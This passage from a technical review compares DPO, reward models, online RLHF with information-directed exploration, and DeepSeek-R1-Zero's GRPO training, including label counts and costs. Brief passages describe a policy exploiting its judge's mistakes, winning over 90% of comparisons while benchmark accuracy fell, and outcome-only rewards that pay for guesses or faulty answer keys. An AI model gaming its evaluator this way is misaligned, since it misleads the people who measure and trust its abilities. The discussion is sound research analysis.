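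Some tests support the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The researchers then looked for tasks on which judging should be no simpler than writing. When summaries were limited to two words, the reward model's pairs raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.

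In another test, the reward was the overlap between the model's summary and a hidden human-written one, and the reward model's pairs brought no improvement. This result is weaker evidence because almost any theory would predict it. The reward model never saw the hidden summaries, so it could hardly have learned to measure the overlap. All these tests were also limited to summarization and small models.

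### When each route needs fewer labels

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why DPO can need more labels than training a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so to choose the first token well it must learn how good the likely continuations are. How good they are depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

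They worked out the difference for an artificial task in which each answer has two tokens and only k of d features affect the reward. With n labels, the reward model's error is roughly proportional to k log d / n, and DPO's to d / n. They cite work on fine-tuned reward models in which about 4% to 8% of the features mattered. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, k log d is about 345, so the reward model would need about a third as many labels as DPO, ignoring constant factors.

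The proof shows that a reward model can save labels, but not that practical training methods achieve the saving. The reward model achieves that error only with a method that searches for the best set of features, which is impractical when there are many. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error that shrinks like √(k log d / n). Their proof that DPO can do no better than d / n applies once n is around d², or a million labels in the example. With that many labels, the faster method's guarantee is worse than DPO's error. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter model and between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, however, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO when labels were scarce.

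With unlimited labels, the comparison depends on what each network is able to represent:

| | Policy can represent the best policy | Policy is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | Reward model and reinforcement learning do at least as well |
| Reward model is too limited | DPO does at least as well | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on small models. The two-stage route did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. They attribute DPO's early advantage over PPO to weak reward models. PPO must also have optimised poorly, because in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, DPO outperformed even a version of PPO that received the true reward.

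DPO can go wrong even with unlimited, error-free labels if the policy can't represent every distribution over the answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, worth 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the starting point, θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the labels compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ to favour the first, which also makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. At θ = 0.5, the best answer's probability has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average reward to 1.88. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would lower θ instead.

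Real policies have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers than parameters, so changing one answer's probability still changes others. DPO's results therefore depend on which pairs people compare as well as how many. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO with extra variables, and found that it predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

Some errors affect both DPO and reward models. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results. Wills and colleagues proved that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error from DPO. The same limit applies to any reward model that gives each answer a single score.

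The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends explicit reward models where labels are scarce, and DPO where the policy can represent people's preferences well. A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, discussed in the next section, found that updating a policy without a reward model did worse than updating it with one, given the same number of labels. The evidence best supports DPO for its simplicity and lower computing needs, and reward models for getting more out of scarce labels.

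### Splitting a fixed annotation budget

Developers also have to decide how many of their labels should be preferences. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of examples between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs for DPO. The total ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of it. The study included more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and covered summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

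Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures contained mostly preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. Demonstrations made up 28% of InstructGPT's labelled training prompts, which is close to the more efficient 25% mixture, though each of its rankings covered at least four answers.

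Leaving out demonstrations altogether was a mistake, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave an answer without working, and 10,000 preference pairs did not reliably teach it the required step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training improved results on a standard set of school problems by 15 to 20%. DPO penalises large departures from the reference model, so it works better when that model already answers in roughly the right way.

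These results are based on equal prices for demonstrations and preferences. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human preference. At those prices, the 5,000 examples would cost about $3,100 to $3,800 and the 20,000 about $10,900 to $18,400. The researchers also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Demonstrations were the better purchase only with small budgets or when they cost much less than preferences.

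The dollar figures are only illustrative, because GPT-4o wrote the answers and chose the preferences for the mathematics task. The study also assumed that prompts were free and did not test any method that uses a reward model. If a reward model learns more from each comparison, the best share of preferences could be different.

### Weak answers that teach a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than the model's own. They attribute the improvement to the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta.

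Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

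Imitation reduced the model's use of headings towards the level in the examples. DPO taught it that more headings are better, so it used far more than any example it had seen, until it made almost every word a heading.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training chat models. Tülu 3 starts from 271,000 prompts, has large models write answers, and uses GPT-4o to score them for about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced everything else with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected, without anyone looking at either. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computing as in the original recipe.

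An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 preferences and 57.2 before preference training. The model that wrote the preferred answers scored 57.5. Even preferred answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.8, raised the average to 59.3 when the rejected answers came from an even smaller model.

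Many of the labels were probably wrong. When GPT-4o compared the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of them, but training on its labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, no improvement. Geng and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that training on such pairs can work even when both teachers are worse than the student. Moving the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one improves it on average, as long as the teachers' mistakes don't happen to reinforce the student's own.

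For anyone buying labels, then, a clear difference within each pair can matter more than an excellent preferred answer. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But a difference was not always enough, since training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both the preferred and rejected answers became less probable during that training, so the student may have been unlearning good behaviour.

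The experiment with headings also shows a risk, because DPO amplifies any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, including unintended ones. Random labelling mistakes tend to average out, but a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not. Model size is a useful guide only where larger models are reliably better, as they are on most benchmarks. It is little help in judging which of two honest opinions people would rather hear or how cautious an answer should be, so developers still need human judgements for those questions.

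### The five counts for a DPO run

In a typical example, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot on a public dataset from Anthropic. They first trained it to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO.

- Human judgements: about 170,000, one for each dialogue.
- Human-written problems or answers: the human side of the 170,000 dialogues. A language model wrote all the answers.
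- Attempts generated: none during training. The dataset already contained about 340,000 answers from another model.
- Computation: roughly 3 × 10^18 operations for both stages, assuming one pass over the data and 300 tokens for each answer with its prompt. At InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters, the same training would take about 2 × 10^20, less than 4% of what OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning and PPO.
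- Money: about $114,000 for the labels at $0.67 each. The computing would take less than a day on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020, so nearly all the cost is human work.

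## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment: the same RLHF result with a tenth of the labels

DPO removes the reward model but still needs human labels, whereas a team at Google DeepMind kept the reward model and tried to reduce the number of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's best method, using fewer than 20,000 labels, matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The labels came from a model standing in for human raters, so nobody has yet shown the same reduction with people. The experiment is still the strongest evidence that RLHF needs so many labels because of how developers usually run it.

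### Why labels go stale

In offline RLHF, all the labels are on the starting model's answers. Training changes the policy until it writes answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model has to score those too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited labels of those first answers can lead to the wrong policy.

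Meta saw a related problem in a chat system that it improved over repeated rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta's reward models correctly predicted only about 55% to 60% of the choices in later batches of one type of chat data and 50% to 55% in another, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch without lowering it on older ones.

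Online training avoids stale labels by collecting them on the policy's current answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between online and offline training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using DPO throughout.

| Training | Wins on open-ended instructions | Accuracy on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
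| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| New answers after every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| New answers after every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Better labels can't explain the gain, because the same reward model picked the preferred answer in every run on open-ended instructions and the same program checked all the mathematics. Refreshing the answers every 10 updates worked almost as well as refreshing them every update. This is encouraging for human labelling, because people take much longer than a reward model to return their choices.

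It isn't fully clear why fresh answers help so much. In an earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), neither the quality of the offline data nor the range of answers it covered could explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing answers.

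### More prompts are not more labels

Asghari and colleagues also cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as finding that RLHF gains little even from a large increase in preference data. The paper's experiments support a narrower conclusion.

The researchers collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, without any new labels, and had a fixed reward model score the answers. The scores kept rising, but accuracy on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. The reward model improved when the researchers gave it more training data. They used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and found that for the same total number of solutions, it was better to have more questions than more solutions per question. Those labels recorded whether a solution was correct, but Meta saw the same trend with human preferences,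 reporting in *Llama 2* (2023) that its reward models were still improving with more data.

So training a policy for longer stopped helping when the reward model didn't change. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even found that results got worse when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. Stronger policies also gained less in Hou and colleagues' experiments. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that the reward model is the bottleneck, which is a reason to keep updating it.

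### Four ways to run RLHF

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family, after supervised fine-tuning but before any RLHF. They took 202,000 prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and other tasks. They trained on 200,000 of these, used 1,000 to choose settings and kept 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt received one label, a choice between two answers. The training prompts made 3,125 batches of 64.

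| Method | Answers the rater compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, starting again with all the labels so far |
| Online | Two of 16 answers from the current policy, chosen at random | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of 16 answers whose comparison looks most informative | After every batch |

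Periodic RLHF works better with shorter intervals, but each interval requires training a new reward model and policy from scratch. The online methods avoid this by adjusting both models slightly after each batch.

### How one label trains the policy on several pairs

In the online method, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two answers per prompt. The reward model trains on these 64 choices and then scores all the answers. For each prompt, the policy trains on the pair the rater compared and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.

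The policy then writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and the rater sees none of them. For each prompt, the policy trains on two pairs of answers: the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and the second-highest with the second-lowest.

With 64 labels, the policy trains on 256 pairs, of which the rater compared about 64. Even on those, the policy learns from the reward model's prediction and not directly from the rater's choice. Basic DPO would have had only the 64 labelled pairs to learn from. With a reward model, the policy can also learn from unlabelled pairs, because each label improves the model's scores for many answers that nobody has compared.

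The researchers also tried to update the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online method that used a reward model. They don't describe the versions they tried, so their results don't rule out a better method without one.

### The affirmative nudge

For an answer y that the reward model compares with another answer, the policy's update is

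change in θ ∝ (p − ½ + ε) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) − KL term

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that y wins. Suppose p is 0.73. Without ε, the better answer has a weight of +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. The affirmative nudge, ε, is a small positive number added to both. If it were 0.02, the weights would be +0.25 and −0.21, so the update would raise the better answer a little more than it lowers the worse one.

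Without this small nudge, the policy improved for a while and then became much worse, as had happened with earlier online methods. The researchers could delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, or go back to a version saved before it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

They don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that making a bad answer less probable doesn't determine which other text becomes more probable. With DPO, both answers in a pair can become less probable, and something similar may happen here. The nudge would counteract this by always pushing the policy slightly towards answers it already writes.

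The KL penalty also differs from InstructGPT's in using a running average of the policy's own recent parameters as its reference, instead of the fixed supervised model. This discourages sudden changes but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time.

### Choosing the most informative pair

The best method also measures how unsure the reward model is. An ordinary reward model ends in a small component called a head, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 more heads. Each combines a small random network that never changes with another that learns from the labels. The heads learn to make similar predictions where the labels give clear evidence, while their random parts keep their predictions different elsewhere, so disagreement among the heads indicates uncertainty. The heads share the large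 network beneath them, so they add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the program sends the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most.

This is different from choosing the pair of answers whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 heads give the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the outcome is as unpredictable as it can be, but the label can't show which heads are right because they all make the same prediction. If half the heads give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label is evidence for one half and against the other. It provides 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits, of information about which half is right.

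In one example from the paper, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them would give almost no information about content. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against more than 200,000

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with more than 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF.

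These methods differ in how they choose training pairs as well as in the age of their labels. The offline policy trained on one random pair of answers per prompt, while the online policies trained partly on the best and worst of 16. A developer could also use a reward model trained offline to pick the best and worst answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports better summarisation results from a similar change. Part of the tenfold gain may therefore come from making better use of each label. If so, a developer with an old set of labels could obtain that part by changing only the training program.

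### The simulated rater was also the judge

The rater was a reward model that Google had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, then picked one at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores. The same model also judged the final test. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that it would pick the trained policy's answer over the starting model's.

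Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the Gemma model, so Gemma could not easily reproduce all of Gemini's preferences. Asghari and colleagues argue that this makes their results more likely to carry over to people, whose choices may also be more complex than a language model can capture.

In other ways, the simulator was easier to learn from than people are. It applied a single standard, and its choices followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Real annotators differ in reliability, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends choosing the annotator as well as the comparison. People also take time to answer, and collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means stopping for them more than 300 times. Larger batches would reduce the waiting. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives a method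 with theoretical guarantees for collecting labels in large batches, although not for language models.

Using the rater as the judge also makes the improvement harder to trust, because a policy can learn a rater's mistakes along with its preferences. An online method may be especially prone to this, since it keeps collecting labels on the policy's latest answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with small models and a weak judge. The policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Stronger judges led to milder trade-offs, and the Gemini rater was probably much stronger than that judge. But Asghari and colleagues report no benchmark scores or human ratings that would show how much of the improvement is real.

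### How a tenfold gain becomes a thousandfold one

The paper also projects that with a million labels, the best method would match offline RLHF with a billion. To get this number, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b take different values for each method. A larger b means that the share of lost comparisons shrinks faster as labels accumulate. Setting the two win rates equal shows how many offline labels would match n labels under the best method, and dividing by n gives

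gain ∝ n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

where b₁ belongs to the best method and b₂ to offline RLHF. If the two were equal, the gain would stay at ten however many labels people supplied. If b₁ is larger, the gain grows without limit.

The paper doesn't give a or b. But a gain of about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂, which is enough to estimate the gains in between.

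| Labels for the best method | Projected gain | Labels for offline RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 66 | 6.6 million |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiment. The last row extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. That far out, small errors in the fit change the estimated gain a lot. The gain at a million labels would be about 230 if b₁ were 1.8 times b₂, and about 70 if b₁ were 1.5 times b₂.

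The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If stale labels keep offline RLHF below some ceiling, it couldn't match the best method with any number of labels, and the gain would be larger than any projection. If the best method levels off first, the gain would shrink. Other formulas can fit offline results too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that a curve based on the square root of a logarithm fits well for 600 to 300,000 offline comparisons, also labelled by a large reward model. It measures reward, not win rate, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

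There is a theoretical reason to expect the gap to grow. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε (here an error, not the nudge) grows like 1/ε² offline but only like log(1/ε) for online DPO. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels offline, but only a fixed number of extra labels online. The online policy improves after each batch, so its next answers are closer to the best ones and the labels on them are more useful. This makes the growth in Asghari and colleagues' projection plausible, but the figure of 1,000 is little more than a guess.

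Other groups can't easily check even the tenfold gain. The researchers write that their aim is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". The paper leaves out the size of the nudge, the strength of the KL penalty and the learning rates, and the prompts are internal to Google.

### Do chosen comparisons beat random ones?

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also used an uncertainty-aware reward model to choose comparisons and needed far fewer of them, but it did not update the language model itself.

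*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection method chose two of them, and an AI judge picked the better one. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives each model's improvement on benchmarks in percentage points.

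| How the method chose the pair | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs that probably differed a lot in quality did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random. For reward models, the two methods did about equally well; they differed by less than 2 points, which the researchers treat as noise.

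This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's result, but the two methods use their labelled pairs differently. DPO trains the policy on the same pairs that the judge compares, and Geng and colleagues found that a clear difference in quality helps. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs mainly to teach the reward model, then train the policy largely on the answers with the highest and lowest scores, so the policy still learns from clear differences. But Melikidze and colleagues' reward models gained little from uncertain pairs, which leaves some doubt about how much the choice of pairs contributed to Google DeepMind's result.

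Researchers also disagree about which comparisons are most useful for training a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs of nearly equal quality because they are the most ambiguous. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how seeking out uncertain answers can fail. In one of their examples, one answer is good and two are bad, but the algorithm's estimates of how each bad answer compares with the good one are uncertain. It therefore keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, and may take an extremely long time to try the good one. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the previous policy.

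Oh and colleagues found that actively choosing which answers to compare gave no better win rates than picking pairs at random. They used online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their selection method picked the prompts with the most unpredictable answers, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, though the method did prevent some collapses in one of the weaker models. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. They tested only one selection method, without a separate reward model to measure uncertainty, so their result doesn't directly contradict Asghari and colleagues'.

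*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to explore without a reward model. It adds to the DPO objective a bonus for answers unlike those in past comparisons, and reports better results than earlier methods.

The evidence for labeling the latest policy's outputs is much stronger than the evidence for carefully choosing which pairs to label. Several groups have found large gains from online training, and Kim and colleagues' proof does not require specially chosen pairs. A developer who wants to use fewer labels should probably first collect them in rounds, each on the latest policy's outputs, before considering an ensemble.

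### The five counts for Google DeepMind's best method

These figures cover training up to 20,000 labels, by which point the best method had matched offline RLHF.

- Human judgements: none collected for the run, which used up to 20,000 simulated choices. Google trained the simulator on an unpublished number of real ones.
- Human-written problems or answers: 20,000 prompts for the labelled comparisons, and possibly as many again for the unlabelled updates. The paper doesn't say how many examples went into the supervised fine-tuning.
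- Attempts generated: about 640,000, or 32 for each label. Offline RLHF with 200,000 labels needed about 800,000, half for the labels and half for training the policy, so the saving in labels did not require more attempts.
- Computation: no published figure. Assuming 300 tokens for each answer with its prompt, generating, scoring and training would take roughly 10^19 operations, not counting the simulator.
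- Money: no published figure. At $0.67 each, 20,000 human labels would cost about $13,400, compared with $134,000 for 200,000.

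## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers

Google DeepMind's method needed fewer labels, but a rater still had to compare answers. When a problem has one correct answer, a program can check it without a rater. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve hard mathematics and programming problems from such checks alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used no preference labels, worked solutions or reward model, but needed about 88,000 problems with known answers or tests. The model made more than five million attempts at them.

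### Dropping the value model and dropping the reward model

PPO uses two learned models: a reward model, which scores finished answers, and a value model, which predicts the average score an unfinished answer will receive once completed. PPO compares the actual score with that prediction.

DeepSeek dropped the value model first. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model with the average score of a group of attempts. This saves a lot of memory and computing, because a value model is usually about as large as the policy. It doesn't reduce the need for human judgement, because the value model learns from the same scores as the policy.

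DeepSeekMath kept a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter policy made 64 attempts at each question from a set of about 144,000, and the reward model scored them. The reward model was trained on attempts that a program had marked right or wrong, so it needed no preference labels either. Training raised the policy's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

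In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) instead kept PPO and its value model but replaced the reward model with a verifier, which gave a correct attempt 10 points and any other attempt none. They named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", but acknowledge that others had already trained models by checking their mathematics answers against known ones. They used 14,973 problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the same number of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

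The gains were small and mostly limited to the skills being trained. An 8-billion-parameter model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. Its average over 12 benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, improved more on MATH, from 59.9% to 67.3%.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, but the results were noisier and accuracy on GSM8K was lower than with the verifier alone. Their method still used a reward model, because PPO worked best when the value model started as a copy of one.

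| Source of the score | With a value model | Without a value model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | InstructGPT | DeepSeekMath |
| Verifier | Tülu 3 | R1-Zero |

Replacing the reward model with a verifier can reduce the need for human labels. Removing the value model saves memory but tends to require more attempts. The RLHF Book notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt than PPO, because each attempt's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group.

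PPO can also do nearly as well as GRPO. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, compares them on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse with its usual settings, but almost caught up when the researchers changed one setting so that PPO relied as little as possible on the value model's predictions partway through an answer. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model reasoning at length may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so an unfinished attempt gives little indication of the final score.

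### From a question to a reward

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It had not been through supervised fine-tuning, so DeepSeek put each question into a template that looks like the beginning of a transcript. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons through a problem inside one pair of tags and then answers it inside another, but it contains no advice on how to reason. The question comes next, and the text stops where the assistant's reply should begin.

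Guo and colleagues skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning the model on worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Written solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

Each attempt then received two equally weighted rewards. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the tags, and the accuracy reward came from a check that varied with the type of problem.

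| Type of problem | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Whether the final answer matches the reference answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Whether the submitted program passes hidden tests of correctness and speed |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Whether the corrected code passes all the unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Whether the model picked the right option out of four to eight |
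| Logic | 15,000 | Whether the chosen option or number is right |

The mathematics problems range from exam questions to international Olympiad problems, and their answers are numbers, expressions or equations. The model must give its final answer in a fixed form, for instance inside a box, so that the program can find it and compare it with the reference. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

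Good tests for programs take more work. The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish theirs. While preparing data for the later R1 model, DeepSeek therefore had an older language model write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 problems. It then used past submissions to select tests that accepted correct programs and caught mistakes in incorrect ones. Those submissions are presumably mostly human work too, although no count of the training data includes them.

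The accuracy reward for every type of problem depends only on the result. A model that guesses among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and a wrong answer would earn it if it matched a faulty answer key. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the model to find its own way of reasoning.

### The GRPO update

For each problem x, the policy makes G attempts, y₁ to y_G, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. For R1-Zero, G was 16. GRPO first turns each reward into an advantage:

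Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Unlike the simpler advantage of score minus average, this one is divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL(πθ, π_ref) ]

where ρᵢ = πθ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x). Here π_old is the policy that made the attempts and πθ is the policy as it is now, so ρᵢ measures how much more probable an attempt has become since the model wrote it. The two policies differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches. By the last batch, 15 updates had already changed the policy.

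As in PPO, the function "clip" limits each update by keeping ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT set ε to about 0.2. DeepSeek set it to 10 when training the later R1 model, so a token in a good attempt could become 11 times as probable before the limit applied. Guo and colleagues found that a lower value cut off the updates for many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

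The last term is the KL penalty, which was weak (β = 0.001). DeepSeek also replaced the reference model π_ref with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the pretrained model. Google DeepMind's running average had a similar effect.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. The average accuracy reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

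| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. A single success among 16 attempts counts 15 times as much as each failure.

If a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. As with the simpler advantage, the policy then learns nothing about the problem, even though the 16 attempts may have run to half a million tokens. But if all 16 answers are wrong and only a few attempts leave out the tags, the policy still learns to use the tags from the format reward.

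### How many attempts R1-Zero made

Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 attempts. Over the whole run it made about 5.3 million attempts, or about 60 for each of the 88,000 problems, compared with about eight for each prompt in InstructGPT's PPO run.

The paper describes the 10,400 steps as 1.6 epochs, or passes over the training problems, which doesn't fit its other figures. At 32 problems a step, the policy worked on 332,800 problems, counting repeats, or about 3.8 passes over 88,000 problems. For 1.6 passes, there would have to be 208,000 problems. The supplement's text counts 8,000 bug-fixing problems on top of 17,000 other coding problems, while its table lists only 17,000 coding problems in total. Leaving out the 8,000 makes the mismatch larger.

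### From 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics exam

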